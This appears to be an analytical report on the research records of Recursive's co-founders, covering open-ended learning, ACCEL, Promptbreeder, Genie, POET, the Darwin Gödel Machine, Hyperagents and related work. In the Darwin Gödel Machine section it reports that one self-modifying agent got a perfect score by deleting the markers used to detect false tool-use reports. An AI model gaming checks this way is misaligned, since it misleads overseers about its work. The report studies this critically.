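The paper argues that an artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. By definition, such a system can do a wide range of tasks better than any human. Human society keeps making discoveries that build on earlier ones, so a superhuman system must be able to do this too. Current foundation models (large models trained on broad data, such as language models) are not open-ended, because an observer who had learned everything in their fixed set of training data would eventually find nothing in their output surprising.

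This much is close to true by definition. But Hughes and colleagues also have to show that larger models and more data will not produce open-endedness anyway, and this is the weakest part of their argument. They say discovery is a skill that comes from experience, so a model could learn it from a fixed dataset only if the dataset recorded how ideas develop, including the guesses and failures, which people seldom write down. They acknowledge that such a dataset is possible but say nobody is likely to be able to collect it efficiently in advance. They offer no estimate or experiment to support this.

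They also expected that improvement from scaling up passive training alone would "soon plateau". The big laboratories now add a lot of reinforcement learning, which is a form of experience, so this prediction is hard to test. Researchers at DeepMind have not settled the question either. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) lists scaling models and data as one of four pathways to superintelligence, alongside new paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. On this evidence, open-ended methods look useful, but calling them "essential" is too strong.

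If a system's discoveries became too advanced for people to follow, people could no longer learn from them, and the system would stop being open-ended for human observers, though it would still be superhuman. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat it as a reason to build systems that keep their results understandable to people, both for safety and because incomprehensible discoveries are not much use.

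The paper remains the closest thing Recursive has to a founding document. It predicts that the fastest route to superhuman AI will be through a system that, inspired by the scientific method, forms hypotheses, tests them and learns from the results. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company's launch announcement said the "fastest path to superintelligence" would be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. In his own explanation, Rocktäschel drew on the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an information barrier, the point at which knowledge grows faster than people can absorb it.

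### ACCEL and the edge of a learner's ability

An agent that practises on random mazes wastes most of its time, because many of them are too easy and others are impossible. ACCEL is a program that looks for mazes of about the right difficulty. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Meta AI funded the work, and Rocktäschel was the last of the seven authors.

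ACCEL chooses levels by their regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the learner currently gets. The regret on level θ is V^θ(π*) − V^θ(π), where π is the learner's current way of acting, π* is the best way, and V^θ is the average score. An example with invented scores uses four mazes in which the reward for reaching the goal shrinks with the time taken.

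| Maze | Best possible score | Learner's score | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open room with the goal in view | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Short maze with one dead end | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Long maze | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing mazes by regret rules out the impossible maze, because even a perfect player would score nothing there. A program that picked the mazes where the learner does worst could not distinguish the impossible maze from the long one. Regret also ranks the short maze above the long one, so the learner gets the simplest problem it can't yet solve.

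In practice, nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so ACCEL estimates regret from how much the learner's results exceed its predictions. The estimate differs from true regret on levels that are far too hard. If the learner predicts a score of zero on the long maze and scores zero, the estimate is near zero, although the true regret is 0.5. This probably does little harm, because the estimate favours mazes that the learner sometimes solves.

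ACCEL keeps a store of high-regret levels and repeatedly does one of two things, choosing between them at random:

1. It generates a new level, lets the learner attempt it without training on it, and adds the level to the store if the estimated regret is high enough.
2. It takes a level from the store, trains the learner on it, and makes a few small changes, such as adding or removing a wall. The learner then attempts the changed level without training, and ACCEL stores that level too if its regret is high enough.

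This works only if small changes to a level usually make small changes to its regret. When they do, editing one good level produces many more. The mazes start as empty rooms and become complicated without anyone instructing the program to complicate them.

ACCEL's main rival was Prioritized Level Replay, an earlier method that Rocktäschel had also helped develop. That method also stores high-regret levels, but finds them only by random sampling. After about 350 million steps of training, the researchers tested the learners on new mazes designed by people. ACCEL's learner solved nearly all of them, while the rival's solved fewer than 80%. On far larger mazes, 51 squares on a side, ACCEL's learner solved 53%, the rival's solved 25%, and the learners from every other method failed. The successful learners more or less followed the left-hand wall, an old method for solving mazes.

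In a second set of tests, a simulated two-legged robot had to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Robots trained with ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible score, almost three times the score of those trained with Prioritized Level Replay. On the hardest courses, a held-out set that combined tall stumps, wide pits and very rough ground, robots trained with ACCEL succeeded only 12% of the time, compared with 1% or 2% for robots trained with other methods.

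Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL with POET, an earlier program that Clune co-wrote, which evolves a population of agents together with their obstacle courses. ACCEL produced courses of similar difficulty with far less practice, though the paper is inconsistent about the amount, giving under 0.05% of POET's practice steps in the introduction and under 0.5% in the results. The comparison is not quite fair to POET, which trains a specialist for each course, whereas ACCEL trains one generalist. When the researchers recreated six of POET's hardest courses, ACCEL's robots rarely completed them.

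ACCEL's main limitation for Recursive's purposes is that people defined the space it searches. It can add walls or widen pits, but a maze editor can only produce mazes. Parker-Holder and colleagues also expected larger spaces to need a way of actively promoting variety, which ACCEL lacks.

### Promptbreeder

Socher wants AI to take over manual work such as writing prompts. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write prompts through a process like selective breeding. Rocktäschel was the last of its five authors, all at Google DeepMind.

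Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. Each unit typically has two task prompts, which the language model receives one after the other when it answers a question, and a mutation prompt, which the same model follows to rewrite a task prompt. One of the mutation prompts supplied at the start reads "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" The program pairs the units at random, tests their task prompts on batches of 100 questions with known answers, and replaces the lower-scoring unit in each pair with an altered copy of the other. It usually repeats this for 20 to 30 generations.

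In the simplest kind of alteration, the model receives the mutation prompt M followed by the task prompt P and writes a new task prompt:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

Sometimes the program rewrites the mutation prompt first, using a third instruction, H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

M′ then produces the next task prompt, and is kept if that prompt does well. Promptbreeder therefore improves both its prompts and its way of improving them, which is a small case of the recursion in Recursive's name. The recursion stops one level up, at H, which asks the model to summarize and improve an instruction. The researchers wrote H, and the program never changes it.

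Fernando and colleagues worked hard to keep the prompts varied. An earlier prompt-writing program, APE, had stopped improving after about three rounds. Promptbreeder has nine ways of altering a prompt and picks one at random each time. One writes a new prompt from the description of the problem. Another gives the model a correct solution and asks what instruction might have led to it. A third shows the model a list of current prompts, leaving out any that are too similar, and asks it to continue the list. In a variant, the list runs from worst to best, but the researchers tell the model that it runs from best to worst, because the model otherwise produced near-copies of the last entry.

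The tests used Google's PaLM 2-L, a language model now long out of date. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, Promptbreeder's best prompts scored 83.9%. With the same model, the best hand-written strategy in the comparison scored 60.5%, but OPRO, another automatic method from about the same time, scored 80.2%. So most of the gain over hand-written prompts came from automating the search, and Promptbreeder's more elaborate breeding added a few points. On a hate-speech classification task, Promptbreeder raised accuracy from 80% with a plain instruction to 89% with two long, intricate ones.

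The researchers also removed the self-referential parts one at a time, and scores fell in nearly every case. The part that helped most was rewording the problem description before any breeding took place. The result is therefore weaker evidence for recursion than it first appears, although the steps that rewrite mutation prompts did contribute.

The winning prompt for the maths problems was the word "SOLUTION". It worked, but it seems to offer nothing to learn from, and under the 2024 definition a system whose outputs teach the observer nothing is not open-ended. The prompt's success may be a quirk of one model rather than a discovery about how to pose maths problems. Rocktäschel also co-wrote the 2024 paper on Rainbow Teaming, a method for automatically searching for a language model's weaknesses, which GV credits the founders with pioneering.

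### Genie, from platform games to Genie 4

ACCEL needs someone to program the maze first. A world model could generate the whole environment, so agents might never run out of places to practise. Earlier world models learned from recordings of what a player saw and which buttons they pressed. There are few such recordings, but the internet has an enormous amount of video without the button presses. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) found a way to train a world model on that video.

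They collected 55 million short clips of two-dimensional platform games, the kind in which a character runs and jumps, and filtered them down to 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. Genie has three parts, and training teaches each a different job:

- The video tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of codes, with 1,024 possible values for each code.
- The latent action model works out what the player did. One half looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and has to describe the change by choosing one of only eight codes. The other half has to reconstruct the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Since it already has the past, the most useful thing the code can convey is what changed, such as a move to the right or a jump.
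- The dynamics model, by far the largest part, with 10.1 billion weights, predicts the codes of the next frame from the earlier frames and the action.

To play, a user supplies a picture, such as a photograph or a child's sketch, and picks a number from 0 to 7. The dynamics model generates the next frame, the user picks again, and so on. The eight actions are unlabelled, so a new player has to learn what each one does by trying it. Their meanings stayed the same from one picture to another.

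Bruce and colleagues checked whether the inferred actions were useful to an agent. They took videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen, and had the latent action model label every step. They trained an agent to predict those labels, then used examples with the real button presses to match the labels to buttons. With only 200 of these examples, the agent did as well as one trained on the real button presses throughout. This shows that Genie can extract skills from video that has no record of the button presses. The experiment did not test whether an agent can learn inside a world that Genie generates, which Bruce and colleagues presented as something for the future.

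The first Genie was also much too slow for that, and its memory was much too short. It produced about one frame a second and kept 16 frames in memory. Later versions improved quickly.

| Version | Date | What the user gets | How long it lasts | Rocktäschel's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genie | February 2024 | Platform games from a picture, at about 1 frame a second | Remembers 16 frames | Concept and project leadership |
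| Genie 2 | 2024 | Roughly three-dimensional worlds from one picture, with ordinary game controls | 10 to 20 seconds | Last of 32 authors |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Worlds from a text description, at 24 frames a second | A few minutes | Thanked for guidance |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Adds sound, speech and more flexible editing during play | About one or two minutes | Had left to co-found Recursive |

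The description of Genie 2 comes from *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a survey of world models. Genie 2's time limit comes from The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025). The author list is in the references of *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026), a paper on another world model.

In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced the first version of Genie that worked in real time. It could keep a place consistent for about a minute after the user turned away. They put SIMA, a DeepMind agent for three-dimensional games, into Genie 3's worlds and gave it goals to reach. They described this as a test of whether the worlds would be suitable for training agents later, although The Tech Portal reported that DeepMind had used Genie 3 to train SIMA. The agent could do little more than move around, and Genie 3 had trouble simulating several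 independent characters at once.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the current version in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites a lower figure from the official model page, about one minute of continuous use, and notes that Google has just extended Genie 3 sessions from one minute to three. The model may be capable of two minutes while subscribers get only one. Either way, Genie 3 now allows longer sessions.

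Google DeepMind has also begun to connect Genie to robotics. In one demonstration, a Gemini model broke a task into steps and Genie 4 simulated a humanoid robot playing checkers. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* points out that two minutes is short for a long training run and that details still drift over time. These errors matter more in training an agent than in play, because the agent may learn to exploit them.

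Rocktäschel's part in Genie became smaller with each version. The 2024 paper credits him, Ashley Edwards and Jack Parker-Holder with the concept and with project leadership. Two other Recursive founders also have some connection with the model, which stayed at Google. Clune gave technical and strategic advice, and several parts of the design build on the vision transformer, an image-recognition network that Dosovitskiy had helped to invent.

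### From generated tasks to self-improvement

A self-improving system has to find a suitable problem, think of several ways to solve it, tell whether an attempt worked, and use what it learns to do better in the next round. Rocktäschel's experiments are most convincing on finding problems. Agents trained with ACCEL did better on mazes and obstacle courses they had never seen, which is what matters for a training method. Genie extends the idea to worlds nobody has programmed, but there is much less evidence that this helps agents.

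The case for keeping variety is also fairly good. Promptbreeder's scores kept rising after APE's had levelled off, and ACCEL benefited from editing stored levels instead of generating each one from scratch. Both programs needed many attempts, which was practical because an attempt at a maze or a batch of maths questions takes very little compute. If each attempt means training a large language model, a system can make far fewer of them, and these results don't show how well the approach would work then.

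These experiments did not test whether an AI system can judge success, because people supplied the measure each time, such as reaching the goal of a maze or matching the answer key in GSM8K. In research, it is often unclear whether a result is real or whether the question was worth asking. Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models to judge what is new and interesting, but neither ACCEL nor Promptbreeder does this.

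Neither program changed how its own model learns. ACCEL chose the levels but did not change the training algorithm, and Promptbreeder did not change the language model's weights. Fernando and colleagues found that Promptbreeder's scores kept rising, but they did not show that each gain made the next one come faster. Clune's experiments, including the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine, come closer to that kind of compounding improvement.

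## Experiments by Jeff Clune, Yuandong Tian and Alexey Dosovitskiy

Of the eight co-founders, Jeff Clune has worked most directly on AI that improves itself. He published a general plan for it in 2019, before language models could write useful programs, and his research group has since built agents that rewrite their own software. Yuandong Tian and Alexey Dosovitskiy have experience training and designing large neural networks.

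Clune was splitting his time between Uber's AI laboratory and the University of Wyoming when he wrote the plan. He later worked at OpenAI and then became a professor at the University of British Columbia. The November 2026 version of his group's latest paper lists him there, not at Recursive. Papers often give the affiliation an author had when they did the work, but Clune may well have kept his university post, as Rocktäschel seems to have done.

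### AI-generating algorithms

Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) described most AI research as a "manual" approach with two phases. Researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and then someone has to combine them into a working machine. Clune listed more than 50 candidate blocks, including attention, memory and planning, and noted that the most ambitious combinations so far had used about six to thirteen. Nobody had a plan for the second phase, which he thought might need an effort like the Apollo program.

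He proposed building an AI-generating algorithm instead, a program that learns how to produce general AI. It would need to automate three things:

- the architecture, meaning the layout of the neural network
- the learning algorithm, meaning the rule that changes the network as it gains experience
- the training environments, including what counts as success in each one

Clune's main argument was that learned features had replaced hand-designed ones, and he expected the same to happen to the machinery of machine learning itself. Socher now makes a similar argument for Recursive. Clune also argued that the approach had already worked once, because Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm that produced the human mind. But evolution had a planet and billions of years, so this shows only that such an algorithm can exist, and Clune acknowledged that making one practical to run was an open question.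 He thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to produce general AI first, but said he was very uncertain.

So far, neither approach has won in the form Clune described. Large language models mostly use a layout people designed, and they learned a great deal from text people wrote. But they also gave Clune's approach a way to make sensible rather than random changes to a program, which it lacked in 2019.

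The paper also explains why a program searching for intelligence should not simply reward it. Breeding bacteria for their scores on IQ tests would make no progress, since every bacterium scores zero. Even when scores vary, selecting for them can lead a search into a dead end. Rewarding engineers for heating food slightly faster would not have produced the microwave oven, because the technology came from radar.

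Clune's answer was to keep a varied collection of good solutions and use any of them as a starting point. He and his colleagues had developed methods for this, called quality-diversity algorithms. When designing robots, for example, such an algorithm keeps the fastest tall, thin robot and the fastest short, fat one, even if one is much slower than the other. In a 2015 Nature paper, Clune and his colleagues used this kind of search to help a damaged robot find a new way to walk within a minute or two.

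Clune considered generating environments the hardest of the three tasks. He admitted that he did not know what reward such a generator should receive.

### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Uber with Clune as one of two senior authors, gave an early demonstration of the third task. POET generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot and trains a separate neural network to control the robot on each course. Rocktäschel's group later compared POET with ACCEL.

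POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats three steps:

1. It copies courses on which the robot already scores at least 200, and randomly changes the gaps, stumps or roughness of the ground. It keeps a new course only if a robot scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial, and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. It trains each network a little more on its own course.
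3. It tries the networks on each other's courses, and replaces a course's network if a visitor does better.

The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. To pass a course, it has to reach the end with a score of at least 230. The researchers trained new networks directly on three courses that POET had generated and solved. The best scores from five attempts were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. Most of these robots reached the kind of dead end that Clune had in mind, where they learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop because standing still loses fewer points than falling.

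The comparison favours POET because the courses came from those POET had solved. In a fairer test, the rival method got the same amount of training and a series of courses that became steadily more like the target. This often worked on the easier targets but not on the harder ones.

The swaps between courses explain much of the difference. In one run, the robot on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied its network to a course with small stumps, where crouching made the robot stumble, and it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved that network back to the flat course. After the same amount of further training, the upright robot scored 349 there and the crouching one 309. With the swaps turned off, POET solved no courses in its hardest category.

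Each run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. POET could only vary the obstacles its designers had given it, so, as Clune pointed out, it could never create a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledged that the original still had trouble balancing creativity against optimization.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

POET improved its robots and their courses, but it could not improve itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a system that could. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for almost any interesting change, so the researchers used tests instead.

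The experiment began with a simple coding agent. It consisted of a language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small Python program that gave the model two tools. One ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite the whole of it. The task was to improve the Python program. Since rewriting an agent is itself a coding task, the researchers assumed that an agent that got better at coding would also get better at rewriting itself. Each round had four steps:

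1. **Pick a parent.** The system chooses an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Rewrite it.** A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes the change to a copy of its own code.
3. **Test the result.** The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, the best agents attempt another 140.
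4. **Store it.** The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The system picks parents at random, but some are more likely than others. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working offspring gets the weight

w = s × h, where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1/(1 + n)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents the system has not yet used much. The chances for three agents with invented scores are as follows.

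| Agent | Tasks solved | Working offspring | s | h | Weight | Chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 11% |

Agent B is the most likely choice although A scores higher, and even C has a chance.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in Python software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but all of the improvement came from changes to the program surrounding the language model. The first and best agents used the same model, which the researchers never retrained. The program gained a tool for replacing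 single passages in a file and a routine that made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best.

The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, about seven points higher, so choosing the best agent by its score on a small set of tasks inflated that score. The SWE-bench figure has not been corrected for this and is probably somewhat too high. There is good evidence that part of the gain was general, though. The agent developed on SWE-bench had never encountered Polyglot, yet it scored 28.9% there, about twice the first agent's score.

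The changes carried over less reliably to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the first agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot, where the tests used OpenAI's o3-mini, improved on the first agent by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 and 1.2 points with Claude 3.7. The paper presents both results as evidence that the improvements generalize, but the Polyglot result hardly supports that claim.

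### How much the self-rewriting contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the system with parts removed to see which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for the 50-task set.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
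| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, one bad change could spoil everything that followed, and the agents barely improved. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

The fourth row shows a version without recursion. The agents in the archive improved, but the first agent did all the rewriting, so better coding skills could not produce better rewrites. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. So recursion accounts for a bit more than a third of the improvement, but most of the gain came from an ordinary language model making many attempts and keeping the results.

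Even that estimate may be generous. A full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-rewriting and the version without the archive cost about $10,000 each. All three ran for 80 rounds, but the researchers did not test the cheaper versions with the full system's budget. They used Polyglot to check whether the results were repeatable, because testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 there, compared with $350 on SWE-bench. Three Polyglot runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

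In a side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool. One agent instead got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' software used to detect the false reports. People noticed because they were reading the code changes, which becomes harder as the changes become more numerous and complicated.

GV says four employees wrote the paper "alongside" Clune, but that count probably includes Clune himself. Robert Lange, the only co-author Amplify Partners does not name as a hire, was at the Tokyo company Sakana AI when he shared the senior role with Clune.

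Amplify Partners also credits Clune's group with inspiring AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent for scientific discovery. Clune's earlier work may have had some influence, but the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot have, because AlphaEvolve came out about two weeks before it and is cited in its paper. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well all its descendants perform as well as by its own score.

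### Hyperagents

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the step that analysed failures and proposed improvements. That step followed instructions that people had written for coding. The assumption that agents that get better at their tasks also get better at rewriting themselves fails outside coding too, since an agent that learned to write better poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

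*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a single program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other rewrites the program and can also rewrite itself. Zhang led the work during an internship at Meta, and the first version of the paper came out in March 2026, two months before Recursive's launch.

The researchers tried the system on two jobs besides coding. In one, it predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that define a reinforcement learning program's goal. It practised by writing rewards that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and was then tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are medians of five runs.

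| Version | Judging papers | Designing robot rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed rewriting part | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The first agent's answers for judging papers were in the wrong format, so it scored zero even when its judgement was sound. Part of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. The system's lead over the version that people had adapted for each job was not statistically significant, so it seems to have worked about as well as that version without needing the manual work.

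The researchers also tested whether the system had become better at improving agents in general. They froze the rewriting parts it had developed on tasks involving papers and robots, then had them improve an agent that marked solutions to olympiad maths problems. After 50 rounds, the agent's score had risen from 0 to 0.620, while with the original rewriting part it stayed at 0. When the researchers transferred only the part that does the task, the score rose by just 0.100. So the useful gain that transferred was in the method of making improvements. For example, the system had written code to track scores across generations and a file of notes for later versions to consult. According to one note, a change meant to make the paper judge less harsh had gone too far, and the judge now accepted 94% of papers.

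This is the best evidence from Clune's group that a system can improve its own ability to improve, but the experienced system's advantage mostly disappeared over a longer run. Over 200 rounds of maths marking, with the rewriting part still able to change, the experienced system reached 0.640 and a new one reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience gave the system a head start, but its progress showed no sign of speeding up. Zhang and colleagues agree that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. In their main experiments, people still chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents, and the language models again stayed the same.

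### The AI Scientist

Clune and Cong Lu also helped develop The AI Scientist, with researchers at Sakana AI and elsewhere. The system is designed to automate a whole research project. It comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the results, writes the paper and reviews it. It can start from a code template that people supply, or work without one and search through a branching series of experiments.

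One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and workshops are smaller and less selective than the conferences that host them, so passing shows little more than that the paper was good enough for reviewers to take seriously. The result was new because one system had carried a project all the way from an idea to a paper that human reviewers would accept. Other AI systems have since produced far more important results.

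Judging the work remains difficult. In the tests for *Hyperagents*, the reviewing program from a later version of The AI Scientist predicted 63% of conference decisions correctly. Perfect accuracy is unrealistic because human reviewers often disagree with each other, but a system that relies on this kind of program to decide which ideas to pursue will often choose badly. The AI Scientist also does not use its findings to improve itself.

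### Yuandong Tian's work on Go and on training costs

Tian studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University and spent more than a decade at Meta. In October 2025 he wrote on X that he was among those affected when the company cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, so he did not give up his job there to join Recursive. His move may still be a sign, as The Next Web presents it, that leading researchers are betting on self-improving AI.

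Tian's best-known project at Meta, then called Facebook, was a program for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned to play at a superhuman level by playing against itself. After each batch of games, its network learned to predict the winner and the moves that a deeper search had selected, so it played better in the next batch. But DeepMind had released neither the code nor the trained network, and few other laboratories could afford to repeat the work. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced a version that anyone could download.

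According to Facebook's *ELF OpenGo* project page, the program won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. It ran on a single graphics processor, and the human players could take as long as they liked. Training it required about 2,000 graphics processors. Facebook says the training took 15 days, while the researchers wrote in their paper that nine were enough to reach superhuman strength.

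ELF OpenGo reproduced an existing method, and other programs soon overtook it. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which by its author's estimate learned about 50 times as efficiently. Leela Zero, a Go program built by volunteers, trained partly on data from ELF OpenGo's networks. The experience relevant to Recursive is in running a very large training loop in which a program generates its own training data. Clune's group had argued in the POET paper that such loops are limited, since no amount of playing Go would produce an AI that could write poetry.

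Tian's later work reduced the memory needed to train language models. A training program needs memory for the network's weights and for the optimizer, which calculates how far to move each weight. Adam, a popular optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (the directions in which it should move) and one of their squares. With Adam, training a model with 7 billion weights takes at least 58 gigabytes, only 14 of which hold the weights.

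Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, found a way to shrink the averages. Tian was one of two senior authors. The gradients for one layer of a network form a table G with m rows and n columns. The researchers showed that, under certain conditions, this table becomes repetitive during training, so that a small number r of patterns can describe most of it. GaLore finds those patterns, stores them in a table P, and computes

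R = PᵀG

R has only r rows. Adam keeps its averages for R, and GaLore uses P to convert the result back into a change to every weight. About every 200 steps, GaLore computes new patterns, so the weights can eventually move in any direction. LoRA, the most common way to save memory, instead freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

According to *GaLore 2* (2025), a follow-up, Adam normally stores 2mn numbers for a layer, while GaLore stores 2nr for the averages and mr for P. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 1,024, the total falls from 33.6 million numbers to 12.6 million, or by 62.5%. In the experiments, GaLore cut optimizer memory by up to 65.5%, and a version that stored the numbers less precisely cut it by up to 82.5%. The researchers showed that a model with 7 billion weights could be trained on one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

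They trained on at most 19.7 billion tokens, which is very little for a model of that size. A model that fits on one card may also still train slowly there. *GaLore 2* lists training at a realistic scale among the original method's unsolved problems. Still, savings like this could help Recursive's software test more ideas that involve training a model.

### Alexey Dosovitskiy and the Vision Transformer

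Dosovitskiy is best known as the first author of *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, a 2020 paper by twelve researchers at Google. It introduced the Vision Transformer, which applies the network design behind language models to images. Until then, most image-recognition networks were convolutional, a design that builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

A transformer compares every item in its input with every other item, which is practical for the words in a paragraph but not for the pixels in a photograph. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels and about 2.5 billion pairs. The Vision Transformer cuts the picture into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which leaves only about 38,000 pairs. Each patch consists of 768 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. The network multiplies these by a table of learned weights to get a vector, adds information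 about the patch's position, and then treats the patches much as a language model treats words.

After training on a very large collection of images, the Vision Transformer matched or beat the best convolutional networks and needed substantially less computing to train. It needed so many images because it had to learn from examples what convolutional networks have built in. The result supports Clune's historical argument that learning eventually replaces design. But people still contributed a lot, because the researchers chose the patches, which no automated architecture search had found.

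The launch announcements don't say where Dosovitskiy worked after Google, but Amplify Partners mentions his research on simulators for robots, reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, and modelling RNA. The RNA work suggests he had moved at least partly into biology before he helped found Recursive.

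## Josh Tobin and Tim Shi's experiments with robots and computer-using agents

Josh Tobin and Tim Shi both worked at OpenAI in its early years. Tobin trained robots to find and handle objects, and Shi trained programs to use web pages with a mouse and keyboard. Newer systems have since surpassed all of their results. But they had to solve a problem that Recursive also faces, which is how to give an agent enough practice when real attempts are slow and expensive.

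According to the podcast Datacast, Tobin studied mathematics at Columbia University, spent two years as a management consultant at McKinsey, and then began a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. He took a robotics class there with Pieter Abbeel and switched to computer science with Abbeel as his adviser, which required him to learn programming. He spent three years of the doctorate as a research scientist at OpenAI, according to TWIML's *Josh Tobin*. Amplify Partners counts him among OpenAI's first 25 people.

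### Domain randomization

Tobin's robots had to work in a laboratory, unlike those that POET and ACCEL trained, which existed only in a simulator. A robot that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts, which takes thousands of hours and can damage the machine. Training in a simulator avoids both problems, but no simulator matches the world exactly, and roboticists call the difference the reality gap. They usually tried to close it by making the simulator more accurate or by adjusting the trained network with real data.

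Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, did neither. They made the simulator vary so much that the real world would look like one more variation. Their network received a single picture of a table and had to give the position of a particular object on it. The simulator had put the object there, so it could supply the right answer for every picture without anyone labelling it. For each new picture, the program chose at random

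- the surface of every object, the table, the floor, the robot and the background, which could be a plain colour, a blend of two colours or a checkerboard
- up to ten other objects to act as distractions
- the number, position and brightness of the lights
- the position of the camera, within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, along with small changes to its angle and field of view

The pictures looked nothing like a real room. But a network trained on images of a cube in thousands of colours and lighting conditions cannot use colour or shadow to find it, so it has to rely on size and shape, which stay the same in a real photograph.

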